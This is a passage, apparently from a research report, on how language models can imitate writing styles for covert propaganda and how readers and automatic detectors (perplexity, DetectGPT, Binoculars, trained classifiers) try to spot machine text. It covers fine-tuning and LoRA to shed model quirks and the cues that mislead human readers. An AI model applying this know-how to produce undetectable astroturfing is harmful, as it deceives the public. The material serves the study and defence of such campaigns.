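Fine-tuning, the usual method of domain adaptation, changes the model itself. Suppose a local newspaper always writes "Cllr" for "Councillor". Each article in the training set makes the model slightly more likely to write "Cllr" before a name and to follow the paper's other habits, including ones nobody has noticed or could describe in a prompt. This makes fine-tuning attractive to the moderately skilled propagandist whom Dawkins and colleagues describe.

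Research on literary style suggests that fine-tuning can be much more effective than prompting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by trained writers and by AI. When the AI was only prompted, readers with graduate training in writing preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the same kind of reader found the AI's imitations closer to the author's style, with an odds ratio of 8.16, where 1 would mean no preference. The study traced the reversal to the loss of typical AI quirks, such as frequent clichés. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. A newspaper's archive or a whole forum can easily contain more text than one author's books, though few individual forum users have written as much as a novelist.

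### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. If W is such a matrix, the method replaces it with

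W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 64, A reduces a list of 4,096 numbers to 64, and B expands those 64 back to 4,096. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the two can be added, but together they have only

64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288

parameters, or about 3% of the original number. The rank limits how complicated the change can be. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) used a rank of 8, which for a matrix of this size means 65,536 trainable parameters, or 0.4%.

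On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. *LoRA* found that quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning on the four models it tested. At two bytes per parameter, the pair of small matrices in the example above, known as an adapter, takes up about 1 megabyte, compared with 34 for the full matrix. Someone with one open-weight model could therefore keep a separate adapter for each newspaper or forum and switch between them.

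### How good is imitation now?

Most recent tests use examples in a prompt and ask the model to imitate one person. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of another text by the same person, and had them write that text. They did this for 400 authors of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. One program then judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author, and another picked the five most likely authors from a list. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, were typical:

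| Kind of text | Judged to have the same author, without examples | With five examples | Right author among five guesses, without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.9% | 97.4% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Emails | 86.0% | 96.4% | 28.9% | 59.6% |
| Forum posts | 53.3% | 65.9% | 19.1% | 35.6% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% | 19.6% | 44.3% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that models could partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggled with informal writing. The results without examples weaken the claim about structured genres. A model given none of a journalist's writing passed as that journalist 94% of the time, because journalists tend to cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. Examples clearly helped with emails. Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference.

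Models appear to do much better in *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, May 2026). The study used texts that Baumler and colleagues had collected from 81 people, including letters, apologies and wedding vows. Each person had written two texts without help. The researchers showed a model one of them as an example and had it write a new text of 100 to 200 words. They then compared the new text with the person's other text using LUAR-MUD, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author end up close together.

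Drafts by o4-mini, an older model that had seen no example, had an average similarity of 0.498 to the person's own writing. Two texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.701, which served as the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.643 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.649. The share of the gap that Opus closed was therefore

(0.643 − 0.498) / (0.701 − 0.498) = 71%

and GPT-5.5 closed 75%. When the people themselves edited the o4-mini drafts to sound more like their own writing, they closed only 24%. That comparison favours the models, which wrote from scratch, while the people had to work from a draft in someone else's style.

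Gupta and Ishihara reported much weaker results with the same program in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026). They gave six models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the person's reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. The success rate was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

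Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Across the 100 reviewers, 690 to 743 of its sentences, depending on the prompt, exactly matched sentences in the examples. The reviewers' own texts had only 58 such matches with one another. In other cases Gemini changed a detail, turning "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into a sentence about "the developers". Instructing it not to copy made little difference. The other models reused too few phrases, fewer than the reviewers did, although favourite phrases are part of a person's style.

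The November study is more recent but tested older models, from December 2025 and January 2026, so some of the difference may be real progress. The November test was also harder, because its reviews were several times as long as the texts in the May study and its threshold was strict. In the May study, an average pair of texts by the same person had a similarity of 0.701, or a distance of 0.299, which would have failed the November test. A model could therefore close three-quarters of the gap and still rarely pass as the author. None of the three studies tested a fine-tuned model.

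### What similarity scores miss

A model can get a high similarity score by copying its examples rather than imitating their style, so Gupta and Ishihara recommend checking every such score for overlap with the examples. Copying also matters for campaigns, because investigators can search for the copied sentences.

Different measures of style can disagree. When Wang and colleagues compared features such as word types and punctuation, 83% of blog imitations were closer to the right author than to any other, compared with 60% of news imitations. But news had scored higher than blogs on their same-author test. These measures can also differ from people's own judgement. In the data that Maier and colleagues used, people's ratings of how much a text sounded like them had a correlation of only 0.24 with LUAR-MUD similarity scores.

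Imitations can be distinguishable from human writing even when the average distance is small. A classifier using the same LUAR-MUD numbers separated the May study's imitations from human texts with an AUROC of 0.95 for Opus and 0.93 for GPT-5.5, although much of the signal for GPT-5.5 was text length.

The tests may also measure the wrong skill for propaganda. A fake forum post only has to sound like it came from a regular, which is easier than passing as a particular person. An article under a newspaper's name has to match a house style that many writers share. Gupta and Ishihara found that, for five of the six models, authors who wrote more consistently were easier to imitate, while an unusual style made no clear difference. If that holds for groups of writers, a newspaper with strict editors would be easier to imitate than its readers' comments.

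## Can readers tell, and why do they so often get it wrong?

Most people are little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a short passage. They tend to assume a person did, and several of the clues they rely on are unrelated to authorship. Some people who regularly write with chatbots are very good at recognising machine-written articles, but it is unclear whether they can do the same with short posts.

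### Experiments with early models

Some early experiments, like the ratings of Grover's articles, measured whether readers believed a text rather than who they thought wrote it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage, in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest. Readers found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the original. They rated the two larger models' stories about as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

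Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 online workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. The passages were about 100 words long and came from stories, local news or recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing, when it was GPT-3, a much larger model. They were no more cautious on the harder GPT-3 test. They still chose "definitely" for about half their answers, and about two-thirds of their guesses in that test were that a person had written the text.

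Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers, all of whom judged GPT-3's writing:

- Written advice about which features to look for raised accuracy to 52%.
- Three practice texts, with the answers and explanations, raised it to 55%.
- Practice on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by the model, raised it to 53%.

Only the improvement from the practice texts was statistically significant, and it came mostly from stories, where accuracy rose from 48% to 57%. The practice also doubled the share of readers' comments about content, rather than spelling or style, from 25% to 50%, but paying attention to content helped only a little.

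In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) turned detection into a game. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A person had written the beginning, and in most rounds a model, usually GPT-2, took over at some point that players had to identify. Students on a university AI course picked the exact sentence in 23.4% of 21,646 guesses, compared with 10% for chance.

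Even an obvious change was easy to miss. When the passage switched to an unrelated newspaper article instead of machine text, players still averaged only 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 overall. Skill also varied a great deal. Students who received a detailed guide, and course credit that depended on their score, improved as they played, while those who received credit just for taking part did not. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on recipes did not significantly change how easily players detected its recipes, though the model was weak enough to make common-sense mistakes either way.

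### Results with newer models

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models make far fewer obvious mistakes. The later test closest to real propaganda is *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,340 people judged invented news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies about British politics, written by people or by 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. For almost every model released since 2022, readers took the output for human writing more than half the time. Two models passed as human more often than the human writers did.

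Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, some of them about images or voices. Of 24 accuracy figures for text, only two were clearly above 50%. This count understates what some readers can do, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two university admissions raters, for example, identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under this method two readers are too few for a result to be clearly above chance. But larger studies in the review did find poor results. In one, 565 people judging whether humans or bots ran social media accounts performed essentially at chance.

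The review also includes a study of text conversations in which people correctly identified their partner 85% of the time when warned that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time when not warned. The study had only 21 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But it points to a problem across the field, because nearly every experiment tells people to look for machine text, while someone scrolling through a forum has no particular reason to.

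In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude that people cannot tell machine text from human text, but their evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. They collected 2,318 ratings of news passages from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between human and machine text. However, machines wrote about 98% of the passages, which leaves only roughly 46 ratings of human writing for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each rated at least five passages would have produced more than 5,000 ratings. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 passages but declined after about 30, which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue. This finding could matter to moderators.

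A more recent study, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), showed readers human-written posts and posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small open-weight model, Gemma 3, had altered. Readers correctly identified 43.0% of the altered posts and 67.3% of the human-written ones, and answered "don't know" for some of the rest. Excluding those answers, they labelled 50% of the altered posts and 25% of the human-written ones as AI-altered.

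This is better than guessing, but not nearly good enough to find rare machine posts. In the earlier example, where machines wrote 10,000 of one million posts, readers with these rates would correctly flag 5,000 posts and wrongly flag 247,500, so only 2% of their flags would be right. Readers recognised the larger model more often, identifying 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude and 37.2% of those altered by the smaller Gemma.

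### Misleading cues

Readers make these errors partly because they look for the wrong things. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), 4,600 people judged whether personal profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites were written by a person or a machine. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying people for correct answers did not help, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

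Readers agreed with one another about the same profile more often than chance would produce, so they must have been using some of the same cues. Jakesch and colleagues measured how each feature of a profile affected readers' guesses and compared this with how the feature was related to the true author.

| Feature of the profile | Effect on the odds that readers guessed AI | Relation to the odds that AI wrote it |
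|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person talk | Lower | No clear relation |
| Family topics | Lower | No clear relation |

Readers were right to be suspicious of nonsense and repetition, but gave them too little weight. They took bad grammar as a sign of a machine when it was a sign of a human, perhaps because they remembered older, clumsier programs. They also took mentions of oneself or one's family as a sign of a human author, but the models wrote about these just as often, having learned from many texts in which people do so.

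Readers would have been somewhat more accurate if they had relied only on the useful cues. The researchers asked a separate group of people to mark profiles as nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A rule that attributed a profile to AI if at least one in three of these people marked it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers who judged authorship directly.

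The mistakes readers share are predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles readers would think were human, then used the predictions to select machine-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Selecting profiles that matched what readers expected of a person achieved this without a more capable model.

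Clark and colleagues found similar confusion in the reasons workers gave for their answers. Some cited spelling mistakes as evidence of a machine and others as evidence of a person, and the same was true of formality and clarity. One GPT-3 story was about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son. A reader attributed it to a person, believing that a machine wouldn't understand such a wish.

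### Why text that fools people can be easy for software

People and software also detect different things. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on text a model produced using different rules for choosing the next token.

Suppose a model chooses among all possible tokens, and one choice in a hundred is odd, as in "The library opens at soup". A passage of 100 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such mistake, and a single mistake may make a reader suspicious. Cutting off the least likely tokens, as Grover's developers did, prevents most of these mistakes and fools more people, but it leaves the text with too many likely words, whereas human writers often choose improbable words that make sense, as in an unusual name or a joke.

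Readers do not notice this excess, because each likely word looks normal on its own. Software can calculate the probability of every token and add up the results, but it may miss a contradiction that any reader would see. According to the survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), the detectors of the time were weak at spotting contradictions because they lacked a deep understanding of meaning.

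How well a model fools human readers is a poor guide to how well it would evade a detector. A detector that relies on word probabilities may even be less likely to flag a clumsy text with many improbable words than a fluent one.

### Short texts and lack of feedback

A short text usually contains less evidence of whether a machine wrote it. Ippolito and colleagues showed raters the first 16 tokens of a passage and then longer excerpts. Even expert raters exceeded 70% accuracy only with the longest excerpts. A short text is also less likely to contradict itself, because a contradiction requires at least two claims.

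Longer texts are not always easier to judge. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024), people judged the origin of ordinary texts correctly 57% of the time but picked out the human social media comment 78% of the time. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), people correctly judged 76% of answers to survey questions, and the odds of being right fell by 6.1% with each additional word. At that rate, ten more words would lower an accuracy of 76% to about 63%.

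A likely explanation is that style can matter more than length. People write comments and survey answers quickly and carelessly, so a chatbot's usual style may stand out. If so, readers' advantage would shrink when a model imitates the community well, and they would be left with the little evidence a short text provides.

Most readers also never find out whether they were right. Someone who mistakes a machine-written post for a neighbour's opinion will probably go on thinking a neighbour wrote it, and someone who wrongly suspects a neighbour is rarely corrected. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of feedback on 254 Czech speakers. Each saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had to pick the human one. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of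 the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not.

Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, people were least accurate when they felt most certain, and were then right less than half the time. They relied heavily on the assumption that human writing is easier to read. Their odds of answering correctly were 7.9 times as high when they found the human passage more readable as when they found the machine's more readable. Among people who got feedback, the ratio was 3.4, so they relied less on this assumption.

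The Czech readers had two advantages that a reader on social media would lack, which may explain why feedback worked here when it had failed in the study by Jakesch and colleagues. They could compare two passages on the same subject side by side, which makes differences easier to see. Milička and colleagues also set GPT-4o to choose the most probable token almost every time, which tends to make a model repeat itself. In the example they print, a mushroom expert says "I love" over and over.

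### Readers who often write with chatbots

The strongest evidence that people can recognise machine text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). They paid freelancers to judge whether a person or a model had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a model wrote the other half using the same headlines.

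Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five others often used models for work such as editing and copywriting. On the same articles, they flagged 93% of the machine texts and only about 3% of the human ones. The researchers had given them no training or feedback, but people who ask a chatbot for text know that a machine wrote the answer, so regular use may train them in much the same way as feedback.

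The five experts then judged 300 articles by people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model. Some of the machine articles had been paraphrased, and o1-pro had written others with instructions to sound more human. The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one article, which matched the best commercial detector, Pangram, and beat all the other detectors in the test.

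Voting accounts for part of this success. Each expert alone was right about 91% of the time on average. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 99% of the time. These five tended to make different mistakes because they looked for different things. One expert took informal language as a sign of a human author and missed every article that o1-pro had written to sound human, but the other four outvoted this reader.

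In explaining their decisions, the experts most often mentioned:

- Vocabulary, in 53% of explanations. They recognised particular words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the non-experts suspected any fancy word.
- Sentence structure, in 36%. Models often list exactly three things or use the pattern "not only ... but also".
- Grammar and punctuation, in 25%. The experts knew that people make more mistakes than models do, while the non-experts believed the opposite.
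- Originality, in 24%. Machine articles seemed safe and lacked surprises or humour.
- Quotations, in 22%. Invented experts all spoke in the same formal way, much like the rest of the article.

One expert also noticed the names. Of the GPT-4o articles, 63% included someone called Emily or Sarah, as did 70% of those by Claude.

Much of this evidence would be missing from a short post. The post about the number 14 bus, for example, has no quotations, invented experts or vague conclusion. Vocabulary is also less useful in short posts. If a model uses one of its favourite words once in every 200 words on average, an 800-word article has only a 2% chance of containing none of them, but a 20-word post has a 90% chance. Russell and colleagues make no claim about how well their readers would judge social media posts.

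The models in the study also wrote in close to their usual style, even when the prompt named a publication. Fine-tuning can remove many of the habits that the experts recognised, and Dawkins and colleagues confirmed in a human study that posts from fine-tuned models are harder to detect. Experience with one model doesn't always transfer to another. One expert, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged none of the human articles in the GPT-4o round but 30% in the round that included Claude's writing.

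The majority vote produced no false positives among 150 human articles, but a sample of this size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2%. The researchers paid each reader $2 per text, so having five people judge a million texts would cost $10 million. Expert readers are therefore better suited to checking a suspicious website or a few important articles than to searching a platform.

### How persuasive is machine-written propaganda?

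Whether readers can identify the author of an argument matters mainly because they don't judge it only on its merits. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured how much a machine-written article could change what people say they believe. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same topics. They then had 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and say whether they agreed with the main claim of each. The participants' answers on the other four topics, for which they had read nothing, served as the comparison.

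| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a prompt edited by a fluent speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, with an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were almost as persuasive as the original propaganda, and a small amount of human work removed most of the remaining difference. Two of the 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and a person could easily have discarded them.

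The last row exaggerates what a propagandist could achieve. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, and a propagandist would not have those results in advance. Some articles will also have ranked first partly by luck, so their scores would probably fall in a second survey.

The study measured agreement immediately after people read an article the researchers gave them. It does not show how long the effect lasted, or how many people would have chosen to read the article. Many Americans also probably had no firm opinion on the topics, such as medical shortages in Syria. Kreps and colleagues used news stories about immigration, a more familiar and divisive subject, and found that neither the human-written nor the machine-written versions changed people's attitudes.

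GPT-3 is several generations old, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to be at least as persuasive. They point out that a propagandist could show people many articles with the same message instead of one. AI may make the most difference by increasing the number of articles. According to *Generative propaganda* (2025), a study of a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

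### Does an AI label weaken the message?

Governments have proposed or passed laws that require labels on AI-generated content. If people discount a message once they know a machine wrote it, labels would make up for their inability to tell on their own. Experiments suggest that labels affect what people think of a text more than what they think of its subject.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It arose because people assumed AI had written the whole article without human supervision. AI labels therefore also penalise accurate reporting by journalists who used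 AI for part of the work.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ran a similar experiment in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a representative sample of 3,861 people and a news article about a proposed policy. The AI label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it.

Persuasive arguments seem to stay persuasive when labelled as AI-generated, too. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some people saw the message labelled as the work of an expert AI model, some as the work of a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100,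 with no significant difference between the groups.

Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so this wasn't because people ignored the label. A big effect is also unlikely, because the study was large enough that its margin of error allows for a loss of at most 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. Older people did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label sound like a recommendation, which a plain label would not.

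*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label did not make a chatbot less persuasive when it argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards.

Labels seem to work better on images than on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated pictures by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. A realistic picture can serve as evidence that something happened, but it loses that value once people know a machine made it, whereas an argument about student athletes is just as strong if a machine wrote it.

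None of these experiments tested astroturfing. Readers could not tell from an AI label that the 300 bus posts all came from one firm, because real residents could also have used a chatbot to write theirs.

Readers would need to know who was behind the posts and what those people wanted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence, but telling them it was an AI did not. The people running a covert operation won't disclose their intent, so someone else has to discover it.

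## How do automatic detectors work?

Automatic detectors of machine-written text differ in what they measure and in what their users need. Some need only a language model to score the text with. Others need examples of the suspected model's writing, or help from the company that runs it. The main kinds are:

| Kind of detector | What it measures | What its user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the text is | A language model that reports probabilities |
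| Trained classifier | Patterns learned from labelled texts | Many texts of known origin, or a finished classifier |
| Style representation | Closeness to known machine writing | A style model and, usually, a few examples |
| Rewriting | How much a model changes the text when rewriting it | Any chatbot |
| Direct question | A chatbot's opinion | Any chatbot |
| Watermark | A hidden pattern in the choice of tokens | A secret key, and a generator that added the pattern |

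All of these perform origin detection, not propaganda detection.

### Token probabilities

Machine-generated text tends to contain more likely words than human writing does. To measure this, a detector runs the text through a scoring model, a language model that calculates how likely each token is, given the tokens before it. The scoring model doesn't have to be the model that generated the text.

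The log-likelihood method averages the logarithms of these probabilities. For a text of N tokens,

average log-likelihood = (1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … ]

Dividing by N makes long and short texts comparable. Researchers often convert the result into perplexity, which Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, define as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

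perplexity = exp(−average log-likelihood)

If a scoring model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.06, and the perplexity is 0.06 to the power of −1/4, or 2.0. The text is as surprising to the model as a series of choices between two equally likely tokens. If the second and fourth tokens instead had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, the perplexity would be 6.8. A detector that flagged every text with a perplexity below 4 would flag the first text but not the second.

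Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, added two further measures. One is a token's rank in the scoring model's list of candidates, where 1 is the most probable. The other is entropy, the scoring model's uncertainty before it reaches the token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v that could come next. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. People often use surprising words even when entropy is low, while programs that exclude unlikely tokens rarely do.

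The GLTR tool colours each token by its rank in a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. A story that GPT-2 wrote about unicorns had no purple words and very few red ones, while a newspaper article and a scientific abstract had many more of both.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested these measures on 50 texts from each of three machine sources and three human ones. A classifier that used only the share of each colour had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used the average probability and 0.63 for one that counted words. The ranks came from a small version of GPT-2, which is closely related to the model that produced two of the machine sources. Ranks from BERT, a different kind of model, worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.85.

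The colours also seemed to help people. In a test, 35 students classified 54.2% of texts correctly without them and 72.3% with them. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who always answered "machine" would have been right 60% of the time. The students saw the coloured texts second, after a short tutorial, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### When predictability misleads

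Plain human prose can have low perplexity too. A librarian who writes "The library will be closed on Monday" uses the words almost anyone would, so a language model predicts them easily. Official notices and match reports are full of stock phrases, and someone writing in a second language may keep to common words. A famous speech can have very low perplexity because the model processed many copies of it in training.

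The opposite error happens because a detector usually has the text but not the prompt. If a user asks for a weather forecast for a city of snails, the word "shell" is likely for the model that received the request, but much less likely for a scoring model that has only the first few words of the answer. Gehrmann and colleagues recognised this limitation in 2019, although in their early trials the prompt's influence seemed to fade fairly quickly.

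### DetectGPT

Later methods try to correct both errors by comparing a text's probability with a standard suited to that text. DetectGPT, from 2023, compares it with slightly altered copies of itself:

1. A program removes some of the words, and a second language model fills the gaps. It does this many times to produce many copies.
2. The scoring model calculates the average log-likelihood, ℓ, of the original and of every copy.
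3. The program subtracts the copies' mean from the original's value and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the copies vary.

score = [ℓ(original) − mean of ℓ(copies)] / standard deviation of ℓ(copies)

This should work because machine-written text consists largely of tokens to which a model assigned high probability, so most changes make the text less probable. People don't choose words by their probability, so changing a human-written text is about as likely to raise its probability as to lower it. The division in the last step keeps a difference from looking large only because the copies' probabilities vary a lot.

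For example, a plainly worded notice written by a person and a paragraph written by a chatbot might both have an average log-likelihood of −2.0, and so the same perplexity. If the notice's copies average −2.05 and the paragraph's copies average −2.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores are 0.5 and 4, and DetectGPT would flag only the chatbot's paragraph.

The method is slow because a test with 100 copies requires scoring 101 texts. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the scoring model. According to Mao and colleagues, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.92 when GPT-J scored its own output, but only 0.6 when GPT-J scored text by GPT-2.

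### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT replaces the altered copies with alternatives for each token. At every position, the scoring model has already calculated the probability of all the tokens it could have chosen. The program can use these to work out what log-probability a token chosen by the model would have on average, without generating anything:

μₜ = Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at position t, given the original text up to that point. If σₜ² is the variance of the same log-probabilities, the score for the whole text is

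score = Σ [log p(xₜ) − μₜ] / √(Σ σₜ²)

The numerator adds up how much more probable the actual tokens were than the model's own choices would be on average. The denominator puts that total on a common scale, as in DetectGPT.

If the scoring model always gives one candidate token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, the expected log-probability per token is −1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The most likely token is 0.35 above that average and the others are 0.35 below it. A text of 100 tokens that uses the most likely one 50 times scores 0, because its average log-probability is also −1.04. A text that uses it 75 times scores 5. Generators that favour likely tokens produce high scores, but a human text can be quite predictable and still score near 0 if its subject leaves few other ways to word it.

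### Binoculars

Binoculars uses two scoring models with the same vocabulary of tokens. It divides the text's log-perplexity under the first model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/N) Σₜ log p₁(xₜ)

log X-PPL = −(1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two models. A low ratio suggests machine text. The denominator estimates how surprising one language model's next word would normally be to another at this point in the text. This is a useful standard when nobody knows which model wrote the text. In the story about snails, almost any next word is surprising, so the numerator and denominator both rise and the ratio changes little.

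| Invented example | log PPL | log X-PPL | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice by a person | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Machine-written forecast for snails | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.73 |

The human notice would look more machine-like than the forecast by perplexity alone, but Binoculars ranks them correctly. The correction isn't perfect, because a person can also write text with lower perplexity than the second model's predictions suggest.

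The randomness of generation can mislead all these methods, according to Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*. A model sometimes picks an unlikely token by chance, which makes that token look human. Wu and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores fluctuate most at the start of a text. They therefore move each token's score closer to its neighbours' scores, but by less near the beginning. The correction adds almost no computation and can improve existing detectors, including DetectGPT.

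### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish human text from machine text. The simplest classifiers use features that researchers choose, such as readability or variety of vocabulary. Others fine-tune a language model that already represents text well, such as RoBERTa, to sort texts into the two groups.

Such a model turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and then into a probability:

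p(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w, b and the parameters of RoBERTa to reduce the error on each example. The error is −log p(machine) for a machine text and −log(1 − p(machine)) for a human one. For a human text, the error is 0.11 if p(machine) is 0.1 and 2.30 if it is 0.9, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

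Some detectors are trained classifiers, such as the one OpenAI made for GPT-2 in 2019. A trained classifier can pick up patterns that nobody has described, and its user doesn't need access to the generator's probabilities. But it may also learn patterns specific to the models and subjects in its training data. Mao and colleagues report that OpenAI's detector failed on text from ChatGPT, and that a classifier trained on 27 models and 10 kinds of text still struggled when both the model and the kind of text were new. Their design represents a text's author, subject area and content separately, so that training can favour signs of machine writing that hold across models and subjects.

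Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors. Pangram is a trained classifier whose developers pair human texts with machine texts on the same subjects and of similar length, so that it cannot rely on differences in subject or length. They also look for human texts that it wrongly flags and add them to the training data. GPTZero initially measured perplexity and how much it varied from sentence to sentence when it started in 2023, and later added trained classifiers. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions some patterns that such services can use, including frequent use of "quietly" and of sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another.

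Pangram matched the expert readers' vote in the study by Russell and colleagues, which used only full-length articles. Puccetti's study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), finds that commercial detectors have the same weaknesses as academic ones, especially on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects.

### Style representations

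Style models such as LUAR-MUD, which represent a text's style as a list of numbers, can also help detect machine-generated text. If one language model's texts have similar lists, an investigator with a few examples can search for other texts with lists like theirs.

The detector averages the lists for the known examples and compares the result, c, with the list for a new text, s, using cosine similarity:

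similarity = (c · s) / (|c| |s|)

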